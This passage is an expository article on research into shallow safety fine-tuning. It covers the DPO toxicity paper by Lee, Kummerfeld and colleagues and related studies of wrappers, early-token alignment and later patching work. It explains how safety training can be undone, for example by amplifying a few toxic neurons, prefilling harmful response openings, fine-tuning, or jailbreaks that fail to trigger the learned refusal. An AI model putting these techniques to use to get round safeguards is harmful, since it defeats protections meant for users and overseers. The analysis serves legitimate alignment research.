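# Jonathan Kummerfeld's paper on DPO and toxicity in the debate over shallow safety fine-tuning

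## What the paper found when preference tuning reduced toxicity

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* that a common way of making language models less toxic leaves the capability for toxic text inside the model and only stops the model from triggering it. Models pick up insults and obscenity from the web text used in pre-training, so developers apply safety fine-tuning, which is further training meant to reduce harmful outputs. In one form, preference tuning, the developer supplies pairs of responses to the same prompt and trains the model to favour the preferred one. The researchers looked inside two models before and after a preference-tuning method called direct preference optimization (DPO). They concluded that capabilities learned in pre-training are "not removed, but rather bypassed", and offered this as an explanation of why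 users can so often break or undo a model's safety training.

Andrew Lee, Xiaoyan Bai, Itamar Pres and Rada Mihalcea of the University of Michigan, Martin Wattenberg of Harvard University, and Jonathan K. Kummerfeld of the University of Sydney wrote *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They presented it at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as an oral, a format reserved for a small share of accepted papers. Kummerfeld, listed fifth of the six, works on natural language processing, mostly on new ways for people to use AI systems. He spent six years as a postdoctoral researcher at Michigan and a year as a visiting scholar at Harvard, according to his account in the University of Sydney's *Academic On Spotlight*.

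Kummerfeld does not seem to have written about the claim separately. The closest he came was *Why DeepSeek's AI leap only puts China in front for now* (2025), a University of Sydney opinion piece about the Chinese company DeepSeek. In it, he describes a last phase of training in which a model learns that one output is better or worse than another, but he does not discuss what that phase changes inside the model. The ICML paper is the available record of his view, and since its authors do not say who did which part, the findings belong to the group.

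### Neurons, keys and values

Both models in the study are transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back, and after the last layer the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Lee and colleagues report that GPT-2 medium, the smaller of the two models, has 24 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 numbers.

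A layer makes its additions in two steps. Attention heads first bring in information from other tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which in GPT-2 medium is a block of 4,096 neurons, then makes its own addition. Each neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v. The model takes the dot product of the key with the residual stream x, a number that is large and positive when the two point the same way, and passes it through a fixed curve f to get the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its value vector to the stream, multiplied by that activation. For the whole block:

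MLP(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … + f(x·kₙ)vₙ

The key determines when the neuron activates, and the value, v, its effect, which can be worked out without running the model. Every token has its own vector, and if the dot product of that vector with v is positive, the neuron makes the token more likely when active. Ranking the whole vocabulary by this dot product shows which tokens the neuron promotes. Lee and colleagues took this technique from earlier work by Mor Geva and co-workers.

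Training could therefore stop a model from swearing in at least two ways. It could alter the value vectors that promote swear words, or it could leave them alone and alter what reaches the matching keys. The second is a bypass, a change that stops a capability from being triggered but leaves the mechanism for it in the weights. Removal is a stronger change, after which nobody can easily recover the capability. Lee and colleagues use both words without defining them. Under the definitions given here, some cases fall between the two, such as a model that has lost its original toxic neurons but would relearn toxicity from a handful of examples.

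### Finding the toxic neurons

Lee and colleagues first looked for where GPT-2 represents toxicity. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, using 561,808 online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. They averaged the last-layer residual stream over each comment and fitted a single direction to separate the two classes. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. That figure is hard to judge because they do not report the balance of toxic and non-toxic comments, and if one class is much rarer, a probe with high overall accuracy may still miss many of the comments in it.

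The researchers searched all of GPT-2's value vectors and kept the 128 closest in direction to the probe. Among the corresponding neurons, neuron 770 in layer 19 promotes common swear words, neuron 771 in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and neuron 255 in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". So "toxicity" in this study covers obscenity, contempt and moral condemnation, with somewhat different neurons for each. When the researchers broke the 128 vectors down into their main shared directions, one of the top three mostly promoted sexual words about women, which they attributed to the dataset and the model.

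To test whether these directions cause toxic text or merely accompany it, the researchers subtracted them from the last layer as the model wrote. The prompts were 1,199 sentence openings from the hardest part of RealToxicityPrompts, a public test set, chosen because they draw extremely toxic continuations from language models. Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector, scored the results. Unmodified GPT-2 scored 0.453. Subtracting the probe direction lowered the score to 0.245, and subtracting only the value vector of neuron 770 lowered it to 0.305. The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

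### The preference training

DPO was a natural method to pick. According to Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, part of a course on training models after pre-training, it appeared in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to build open versions of the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. One common form of the older method first trains a separate reward model to predict people's preferences. DPO skips that step and learns from the pairs directly, by minimising this loss:

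L = −E[ log σ( β log P − β log N ) ]

where P = π_θ(y₊ | w) / π_ref(y₊ | w) and N = π_θ(y₋ | w) / π_ref(y₋ | w).

Here w is the prompt, y₊ the preferred (non-toxic) continuation and y₋ the rejected (toxic) one. π_θ is the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy of the original. P is the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of the non-toxic continuation, and N is the same factor for the toxic one. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all pairs. The constant β, 0.1 in this experiment, sets how far the model has to move from the original to reach a low loss; a smaller β lets it move further.

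Before training, P and N are both 1, so their logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the non-toxic continuation and halves that of the toxic one, the loss falls to about 0.626. The formula uses only probabilities of text and has no term for neurons or weights, so a model that has deleted its toxic neurons and one that has merely stopped activating them can have the same loss.

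The group created 24,576 training pairs, using sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's output when choosing the most likely token at each step. For the rejected continuation, they used PPLM, a technique that shifts a model's activations toward a chosen attribute as it generates text. They used their own toxicity probe to steer it toward toxic text. Training converged after about 6,700 pairs.

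Two features of this design bear on the result. The preferred text was GPT-2's own output, so the model only had to learn what to avoid, which favours small changes. The researchers also used the same probe direction to identify the toxic neurons and to generate the toxic examples, so the training pushed against the same direction they later analysed. Toxic text written by people might have involved other parts of the model.

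DPO reduced the toxicity score on the 1,199 prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, somewhat lower than the score after any of the subtractions. Given the opening "You are such a piece of", the original model continued with an obscenity and the tuned one with "work". Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 23.34. F1, the overlap between the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real ones, stayed about the same (0.193 before, 0.195 after). Both checks use Wikipedia text, as the training prompts did, so they provide little evidence about side effects on other kinds of writing.

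### A small shift spread over many neurons

Lee and colleagues compared the weights before and after DPO and found that they had barely changed. Every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. The keys and values of the toxic neurons were also practically unchanged.

The small change in the weights is weaker evidence for a bypass than it looks, because the training settings left the weights little room to move, whatever happened to the model's behaviour. Lee and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth and made fewer than 1,700 updates, each on a batch of four pairs. They suggest a different cause, which is that preference tuning keeps a model near its starting point by penalising KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). They conjecture that this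 penalty spreads the change thinly over all layers, whereas Jain and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned models without it, found changes concentrated in late layers. Lee and colleagues did not test the conjecture by training with and without the penalty.

On the same 1,199 prompts, the leading toxic neurons fired much less after DPO. Their keys had not changed, so the residual stream reaching them must have changed. The researchers subtracted the old stream from the new one just before the MLP in layer 19, where neuron 770 sits, and found a shift, which they call an offset, in a consistent direction across prompts. In their account, each toxic neuron fires when the stream is in a region determined by the neuron's key, and the offset moves the stream out of that region.

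To find the source of the offset, the group compared its direction with the direction in which each value vector in the earlier layers had moved during training. To their surprise, most had moved the opposite way, and more so in the layers close to layer 19. These movements still produce the offset because GPT-2's curve f, called GELU, gives a slightly negative output instead of zero for moderately negative inputs. Most neurons are inactive at any given moment, so most have a small negative activation, which reverses the shift in their value vectors and pushes the output in the direction of the offset.

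A made-up example, with changes larger than the real ones, shows the arithmetic. In this example, the offset points right. An inactive neuron has an activation of −0.1, and before DPO its value vector reaches 0.30 to the right, so it adds −0.1 × 0.30 = −0.030 to the stream. Training moves the value vector slightly left, to 0.29. The neuron now adds −0.1 × 0.29 = −0.029, which leaves the stream 0.001 further right. If 2,000 of the roughly 78,000 neurons before layer 19 do the same, the stream moves 2 units right. A toxic neuron whose key has length 1 and points left had a dot product of 1.5 with the stream before the shift, and has one of −0.5 after it. Its activation drops from about 1.40 to about −0.15, so it no longer pushes the model toward swear words, although its key and value haven't changed.

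The account fits the measurements, which show that the value vectors moved in a direction that would help produce the offset. But the measurements do not show how much of the offset came from this movement and how much came from the attention heads or from changes in the earlier neurons' keys.

### Turning the neurons back up

If preference tuning leaves the toxic neurons intact and only lowers their activation, then amplifying them should bring the toxicity back. Lee and colleagues tested this by amplifying the response of seven toxic neurons in the tuned GPT-2, without retraining it. The toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above the original model's 0.453, while perplexity and F1 hardly changed.

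This is strong evidence that DPO's reduction in toxicity is easy to undo. Someone with access to the weights could restore all the lost toxicity by editing seven of roughly 98,000 neurons, which is little effort by any reasonable standard. It is weaker evidence that DPO made the model less toxic by avoiding those neurons. Amplifying neurons that promote swear words would presumably make any version of GPT-2 swear more, and the group doesn't report amplifying the same neurons in the original model, or seven other neurons, for comparison. The close match between 0.458 and 0.453 also depends on how much the group chose to amplify the neurons. In a later study, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, estimated that the toxic neurons account for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect.

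The group's description of the test doesn't quite match their equations. They amplified the neurons by lengthening their keys, and they say this enlarges the toxic regions. But their equations leave out bias terms, so a longer key has a positive dot product with exactly the same streams as a shorter one, and the regions stay the same. Lengthening a key only makes its neuron fire more strongly where it already fires. The tuned model's residual stream must therefore still have been passing through some toxic regions on some prompts, which means the offset had reduced the activations without eliminating them.

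### A partial reversal in Llama-2

The preprint that Lee and colleagues posted in January 2024 covered only GPT-2 medium. For the conference version, they repeated the work on Llama-2 7B, a larger and newer model from Meta. DPO again lowered toxicity, from 0.359 to 0.138, and again left every parameter with a cosine similarity above 0.99. The mechanism differed, though, in that the group did not see earlier value vectors shifting the stream away from toxic regions.

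In Llama-2, each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers that the model computes from the residual stream: a gate, which is close to zero when the neuron is off, and a second, ungated number. After DPO, both were lower for the leading toxic neurons, and the group describes the gates as having turned those neurons off. They then tried to reverse the effect by forcing open the gates of a few toxic neurons and, separately, by strengthening the second number.

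| Model and condition | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, original | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.193 |
| GPT-2 medium, after DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.195 |
| GPT-2 medium, seven toxic neurons amplified | 0.458 | 23.30 | 0.195 |
| Llama-2 7B, original | 0.359 | 6.095 | 0.227 |
| Llama-2 7B, after DPO | 0.138 | 6.587 | 0.194 |
| Llama-2 7B, toxic gates opened | 0.217 | 6.596 | 0.195 |
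| Llama-2 7B, second number strengthened | 0.244 | 6.648 | 0.194 |

DPO lowered Llama-2's toxicity score by 0.221. Opening the gates reversed 0.079 of that drop, about 36%, and strengthening the second number reversed 0.106, about 48%. The reversal was full in GPT-2 but only partial in Llama-2, although Lee and colleagues write in their abstract of reverting "the models" to their toxic behaviour.

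The limits of the interventions may explain the shortfall. DPO had lowered both numbers, but each intervention restored only one, and the group reports no test that combined the two. DPO may also have suppressed more toxic neurons than the few they reactivated. But DPO cut Llama-2's F1 score, which measures overlap with real Wikipedia text, from 0.227 to 0.194. GPT-2 had no such loss, and neither intervention reversed it in Llama-2. Subtracting a toxic direction from the original Llama-2 had reduced toxicity with a similar rise in perplexity, but left F1 at 0.225. DPO evidently changed something in Llama-2 besides the activity of those few toxic neurons, and the experiment does not identify what.

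## Two other accounts of why safety training is shallow

Two other groups reached similar conclusions in different ways at about the same time. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, found that fine-tuning rarely changes what a model can do and usually adds a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, which they call shallow safety alignment. Both findings differ from the one about toxic neurons, and the wrapper finding partly conflicts with it.

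### Wrappers in a counting task

Nobody can list the capabilities of a model trained on web text, so it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning has removed one. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by building models with capabilities they had chosen. They made some with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. They trained others from scratch on strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar, which generates each string by applying rules picked at random.

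In the main experiment, the researchers pre-trained a small transformer to count how often a given letter, usually a, appears in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count b's. In some versions they planted a shortcut by giving many or all of the training strings exactly one more b than a. A model could fit this data by learning to count b's, or it could use a wrapper, which means it would keep counting a's and add one.

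When pre-training had included very few examples of counting b's, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings that fitted the shortcut. It also became much worse at counting a's, though three checks suggested that it still had the ability. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons, chosen for their effect on the old task, restored its performance at counting a's and made it worse at the new task. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from the intermediate layers. In the compiled models, where attention patterns are easy to interpret, the model still attended to the a's. The researchers could often trace the added step to particular neurons or layers in the second half of the network.

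They also retrained the fine-tuned models on the original task and counted the steps until the old ability returned. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, models that had seen many b's in pre-training recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had seen very few, the ones that learned the wrapper, took about 3,000. A comparison model that had only learned to count b's took 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and needed a larger learning rate. The abstract's description of revival "after only a few gradient steps" overstates the speed for the wrapper models, which needed only about a third fewer steps than the comparison model.

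A more realistic test provides better evidence. The group trained language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. The most effective of three training recipes cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a control model that had never seen twists in pre-training. The researchers then trained both models on stories with twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories had a twist, against 31% of the control's. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 44%. By 3,000 steps, the control was slightly ahead.

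The wrapper result also depends on a low learning rate. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the pre-training rate. At the higher of these, the probe sometimes could no longer detect the a's, and the compiled models sometimes stopped attending to them. Developers usually fine-tune at low learning rates, so the finding applies to common practice, but it does not show that fine-tuning cannot remove a capability.

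### Separate clusters for safe and unsafe requests

In a follow-up, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied safety more directly than they could with letter counting. They trained transformers with six blocks and about three million parameters to follow artificial instructions. Each instruction combined an operation with material to apply it to, and only the combination determined whether it was unsafe. They compare this to the word "design", which is harmless before "a cycle" but not before "a bomb". They then trained the transformers to answer unsafe instructions with a single null token, which stands for a refusal. They tried three methods: supervised training on the desired outputs, DPO, and unlearning, which also penalises the model for the unwanted outputs.

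For each layer, the researchers computed the average activation for safe instructions and for unsafe ones, then checked which average each new instruction was closer to. After safety fine-tuning, safe and unsafe instructions formed separate clusters. The gap was widest in the deeper layers, and wider with DPO and unlearning than with supervised training. The change in the weights strongly affected unsafe instructions but had almost no effect on safe ones. When the researchers made this change larger than supervised training had, the model resisted more jailbreaks, which is good evidence that the change causes the refusals.

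The study also suggests that jailbreaks work because they fail to trigger the wrapper. The prompts that got past the safety training produced activations much like those of safe instructions, so the learned change barely affected them.

The group found similar clusters in the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, but not in the pre-trained Llama-2. However, Meta had trained the chat versions both to follow instructions and to be safe, and it did not release a version from between the two stages, so the clusters in the Llama models could come partly from learning to follow instructions.

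### Where the change happens

Lee and colleagues found tiny changes spread across every layer of GPT-2, while Jain and colleagues in 2023 found wrappers in a few neurons, often in later layers. Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in preference tuning explains the difference by discouraging any one weight from moving far, but this explanation is untested.

The conjecture has a gap, because the penalty depends on the probabilities a model gives to text, not on how far its weights have moved. A large change to a few late neurons that fire only on toxic prompts would leave the probabilities of most text unchanged, so the penalty would be small. The penalty itself doesn't favour many small changes over a few large ones. The two experiments also differed in model size, task, data and learning rate, any of which could matter.

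The conflict may also be smaller than it looks, because the groups measured different things and the same model could produce both results. Lee and colleagues compared weights before and after training, which shows how much each weight changed but not which changes mattered. Jain and colleagues looked for neurons whose deletion restored the old ability. Their method identifies the neurons that mattered, but the others may have changed too.

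Later work supports Lee and colleagues on the spread of the changes, but not on the cause. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, examined ten models and seven training algorithms, including DPO. Training changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters, but these were scattered through nearly all the weight matrices. KL penalties had "limited impact" on how many parameters changed. The researchers conjecture that the main cause is training on text close to what the model would write anyway. That would fit the GPT-2 experiment, where the preferred text was the model's own output. Still, the researchers measured how many parameters change, which doesn't directly test the conjecture about whether the changes concentrate in late layers.

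In 2024, Jain and colleagues compared DPO with supervised training that had no KL penalty. They found the same kind of weight change with both, though it was stronger with DPO. But in the synthetic models they mainly examined the weights of the last two blocks, so their results do not show whether DPO spread its changes more widely.

### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues did not look inside the models at all. They compared the outputs of two pre-trained models, Meta's Llama-2-7B from 2023 and Google's Gemma-7B from 2024, with those of the safety-trained versions. They took 330 harmful instructions from a test set called HEx-PHI and paired each with a harmful answer written by another model. Then they went through each answer token by token and measured how much the two versions disagreed about what should come next:

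D_KL( π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) )

Here x is the instruction, y_<k is the part of the harmful answer before token k, and each π gives a model's probabilities for token k. Suppose the next word can only be "Sorry" or "Sure". If the aligned model gives "Sorry" a probability of 95% and the base model gives it 5%, the divergence is about 2.65. If those probabilities are 60% and 55% instead, the divergence is about 0.005.

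The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Safety training had made the models unlikely to begin a harmful answer, but had done little to change how they would continue one. When a response already began with part of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models often continued it, and they did so in more than half of cases when the beginning was longer.

Another test showed how much a response's opening words alone can affect whether it is harmful. The safety-trained Llama model began 96.1% of its responses to HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". So the researchers started the base models' responses with a refusal, although these models had no safety training. GPT-4 judged whether the full responses were harmful.

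| Model | Harmful, no opening supplied | Harmful, response starts "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 68.6% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, safety-trained | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B, base | 85.4% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-7B, safety-trained | 2.1% | 0% |

When its response began with the right five words of refusal, a base model was almost as safe as one with safety training. "I apologize" alone still left about 14% of responses harmful in both base models. Refusal openings probably work because pre-training text rarely continues a refusal by complying, so the models had already learned to keep refusing once they started. This test shows only that a shortcut exists, and the evidence that safety training uses it comes from the token-by-token comparison.

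Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to start with a refusal. In supervised training, the model imitates answers written by people, who do not begin to explain how to build a bomb and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded or penalized for its own responses. Once it nearly always starts with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it receives almost no penalty for what would have followed. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token. If the first probability is 0, the product is 0, even if the second is 1.

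More recently, in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to derive the pattern from the mathematics of training. They argue that after a few words of refusal, the base model already assigns high probability to the rest, so training has little left to correct. Their proof assumes that the probability of each later token approaches 1. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they found that this probability rose sharply after the first few tokens, but they defend values of around 0.5 as high for ordinary language. At 0.5, their upper bound on the training signal is too loose to rule anything out, so the measurements support their general argument more than their proof.

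Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues instead that the training signal at each token depends on how much that token changes the expected harm of the whole response. Once the response is clearly harmful or clearly harmless, later tokens cannot change that, so they get no signal. If so, training should have the most effect around the tokens that decide whether the response is harmful, wherever they fall. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its model writes an assessment of the request and commits to a decision before replying, and the trained and untrained versions diverge most around that decision, not at the first tokens.

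The pattern may not be specific to safety. Qi and colleagues note that Bill Yuchen Lin and co-workers had already seen differences between base and fine-tuned models fade over the course of ordinary responses. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the concentration on early tokens to how language models are trained in general, whether by supervised learning, reinforcement learning or DPO. Divergence may be low late in a response partly because any two related models make similar predictions once they have enough preceding text.

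Qi and colleagues also found that a little further fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals, and that it changes the first few tokens most.

### Three meanings of "shallow"

The three accounts use different evidence, and the word "shallow" means something different in each.

| What "shallow" means | What the researchers compared | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Small weight changes leave the machinery in place (Lee and colleagues) | Weights and activations before and after DPO | GPT-2 medium (2019), Llama-2 7B (2023) |
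| A wrapper sits on top of intact capabilities (Jain and colleagues) | Effects of deleting neurons, probing and retraining | Small models built for the experiments |
| The effect is confined to early tokens (Qi and colleagues) | Output probabilities at each position | Llama-2-7B (2023), Gemma-7B (2024) |

Each of these could be true without the others. Small weight changes can be spread over every layer, as in GPT-2, so they need not form a wrapper. Their effect need not fade after a few tokens either, because a shift in the residual stream can act at every position. Swear words can appear anywhere in a sentence, and the GPT-2 model learned to avoid them without learning a standard refusal. A wrapper could consist of large changes to a few neurons, and its effect need not be limited to early tokens. In the counting task, the answer is a single count, so there are no later tokens that the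 effect could fail to reach.

An effect confined to early tokens implies that the capability survives, because the model can still continue a harmful answer. It does not show how much training changed the weights, or in which layers. A model with shallow safety behavior may still have a deeper representation of harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that if the marker that opens the assistant's turn is inserted again partway through a response, the model's activations at that marker clearly separate harmful content from harmless content. Safety training can also be easy to undo even when the model can refuse well past the first tokens. Qi and colleagues trained such a model, and it remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

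The papers both claim that a capability from pre-training can survive fine-tuning that hides it. But they studied different capabilities, and evidence that a toy model can still count a's adds little to the case that GPT-2's toxic neurons explain its behaviour after DPO. The 2024 study by Jain and colleagues obscures this difference by listing the DPO paper and the counting study together among works showing that safety fine-tuning "minimally alters a model", although the counting study involved no safety training. Qi and colleagues were more careful, calling the counting study "distinct but somewhat related" and suggesting that safety may have more than one kind of depth. They did not cite the DPO paper.

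The word "shallow" has since gained a fourth meaning. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) call alignment shallow when a model rejects harmful prompts without reasoning about why they are harmful. In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described the safety training of current models as "known to be shallow", citing Qi and colleagues, who measured models released in 2023 and 2024.

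## Later tests of whether the capability is only bypassed

Andrew Lee, the first author of the 2024 DPO paper, later co-wrote a study with Yang and colleagues showing that the earlier paper's explanation was incomplete. To estimate how much of DPO's effect comes from reducing the activation of toxic neurons, they used the 2024 paper's toxicity pairs to train GPT-2 medium and three newer models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B.

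### Patching the toxic neurons

The researchers' main test was activation patching, which copies activations from one model or run into another to measure their effect. They ran each tuned model on the 1,199 prompts from the 2024 experiment and recorded every neuron's average activation over 20 generated tokens. They then held the original model's toxic neurons at those averages while it continued the same prompts. If DPO works mainly by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, the patched model's output should be nearly as non-toxic as the tuned model's.

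In GPT-2, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.210. Patching the 256 neurons closest in direction to the toxicity probe lowered it only to 0.465, which is 24% of DPO's reduction. These scores come from Detoxify, an open-source classifier, and are not comparable with those in the 2024 paper, which used Perspective API.

| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
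|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

With a looser definition of "toxic neuron", patching reproduces more of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but not in Llama. Yang and colleagues also patched every neuron that pointed toward toxicity, was active before training and pushed less toward toxicity afterwards. Patching the roughly 4,000 such neurons in GPT-2 reproduced 41% of DPO's effect, while patching the roughly 61,000 in Llama still reproduced only 3%.

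The patching test was also fairly favorable to the view that DPO works by suppressing toxic neurons. A neuron held at its average activation cannot spike just before a swear word, as it sometimes could in the tuned model, so the patch probably suppressed these neurons at least as much as DPO did.

An earlier workshop version, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, estimated the toxic neurons' share at 31.8%. It measured changes along the probe's direction inside the model rather than in the toxicity of its text, so both estimates can be right.

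### Small shifts across the whole network

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's push toward toxicity fell during training:

Δ = (m·v − m′·v′) · w

Here m is the neuron's average activation before DPO, v is its value vector before DPO, and m′ and v′ are the same quantities after DPO. The vector w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. A positive Δ means that the neuron pushes less toward toxicity than before.

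In GPT-2, Δ was positive for 58% of neurons and negative for the rest. In the newer models, it was positive for 52% or 53%. DPO's effect inside the MLP layers is therefore the difference between two large, opposing sums. The researchers sorted the neurons with a positive Δ into four groups by the direction of the value vector and the sign of the activation before training.

| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | What lowers toxicity | Share of these neurons in GPT-2 |
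|---|---|---|---|
| Toward toxicity | Positive | Activation falls | 6.9% |
| Toward toxicity | Negative | Activation becomes more negative | 39.1% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Activation rises | 3.2% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Activation rises toward zero | 50.9% |

Neurons in the largest group have value vectors that point away from toxicity, but their activations are slightly negative, so they add a little toxicity to the residual stream. For example, a neuron with an activation of −0.10 and a value vector that reaches 1 unit away from toxicity adds 0.10 units of toxicity. If DPO raises the activation to −0.09, the neuron adds 0.09 units. That reduction is tiny, but GPT-2 has about 29,000 neurons in this group.

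Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 (0.139) and Mistral (0.138), and almost as much in Llama (0.278) and Gemma (0.260). Yang and colleagues conclude that the groups together reproduce DPO's effect.

This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the four groups include every neuron with a positive Δ and exclude every neuron that shifted toward toxicity. Even if training had shifted activations at random, patching only the shifts away from toxicity would presumably have made the original model less toxic. The shifts do look close to random. In GPT-2, the correlation between a neuron's shift and how closely the neuron points toward toxicity was 0.004.

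A further experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't use the tuned model's activations. The researchers changed the activations of about 55% of the original model's neurons by 1% each, lowering those of neurons that point toward toxicity and raising those of neurons that point away. This reduced toxicity as much as DPO did in Llama and more than DPO did in the other three models, by margins that ranged from slight to clear, though the models' text overlapped less with real Wikipedia text. Tiny shifts across about half the neurons can therefore reduce toxicity as much as DPO does, but it is less certain that DPO itself works this way.

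Yang and colleagues still consider the safety change shallow. The value vectors hardly moved, with a cosine similarity to the originals of about 0.99, and nearly half the neurons ended up pushing more toward toxicity. They describe the harmful capabilities as "merely thinly masked" and suggest that a small disruption anywhere in the network could bring them back. They did not test this, and the opposite is also plausible, because small random disruptions might mostly cancel out if no single neuron matters much.

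### What can restore toxicity and what reduced it

These results don't necessarily conflict with the 2024 reactivation test by Lee and colleagues, which showed what can restore toxicity but not what had reduced it. Turning up a heater can warm a room that cooled because someone opened a window, so the warming doesn't show that the heater had been turned down.

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *GloSS over Toxicity*, ran a comparison that the 2024 paper lacked. They amplified toxic neurons tenfold in the original GPT-2, which had no preference tuning to undo, and toxicity rose rapidly. The reactivation test would therefore probably have produced toxic text whatever DPO had done. When the researchers suppressed the neurons instead, toxicity fell by less than 0.08, and suppressing more of them did not help, so DPO could not have achieved much by suppressing those neurons alone. The 0.08 is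 close to the drop that Yang and colleagues measured with the same classifier, though Duan and colleagues scored only the first ten tokens of each continuation.

In 2024, Lee and colleagues greatly reduced toxicity by subtracting a single toxic neuron's value vector from the last layer. This is a much bigger intervention than switching the neuron off, because it moves the residual stream away from a toxic direction at every token, regardless of which neurons had moved it in that direction.

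Duan and colleagues argue that directions shared across layers matter more for toxicity than individual neurons do. They compared the MLP outputs for toxic and non-toxic text in each layer and extracted the main directions of difference. The five most toxic directions came from layers 14 to 21 and were nearly identical. Adding one of them to the average activations in the first or last layer made swear words the top predictions there. They call the space spanned by these shared directions a global toxic subspace and report that deleting it from the MLP weights reduced toxicity more than DPO did.

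This may also explain why *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) got poor results when it tried to remove toxicity with a method modelled on one for erasing factual knowledge. It then switched to a method that acts on several layers at once.

### Reading toxicity from the activations

If DPO leaves a model's representation of toxicity unchanged, a probe should still be able to tell from the model's activations whether its response is toxic. Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested this in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. They sampled five responses to each of 10,000 prompts and used a text classifier to choose the least toxic as the preferred response and the most toxic as the rejected one. DPO on these pairs cut the share of toxic responses from 23% to 11%.

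They measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random toxic response a higher score than a random non-toxic one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes they trained before DPO and did not use in the DPO training scored 0.866 afterwards. New probes they trained on the tuned model scored 0.770. Both scores are well above chance, but DPO had evidently made toxicity harder for probes to detect, which would not be expected if it only bypassed the capability.

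The result is fragile, as Wehner and Fritz acknowledge. They ran each experiment only once, and the new probes oddly did worse than the old ones, even though the new ones were fitted to the tuned model. A cleaner model gives a new probe fewer toxic examples to learn from, which may partly explain this. It can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers used probes instead of the text classifier to choose the preferred responses, DPO left the model almost as clean (14% to 15% toxic), but the AUCs stayed between 0.926 and 0.994. How developers choose training pairs may therefore affect how much of the representation survives.

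The training objective also affects how deep the change goes. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) used the 2024 paper's pairs but trained models to make toxic and non-toxic text indistinguishable in their internal representations. It reports large changes in the neurons that encode toxicity, and better resistance than DPO to fine-tuning meant to restore the toxicity. Training on the 2024 paper's data therefore doesn't have to produce a change as shallow as the one in its experiment.

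### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

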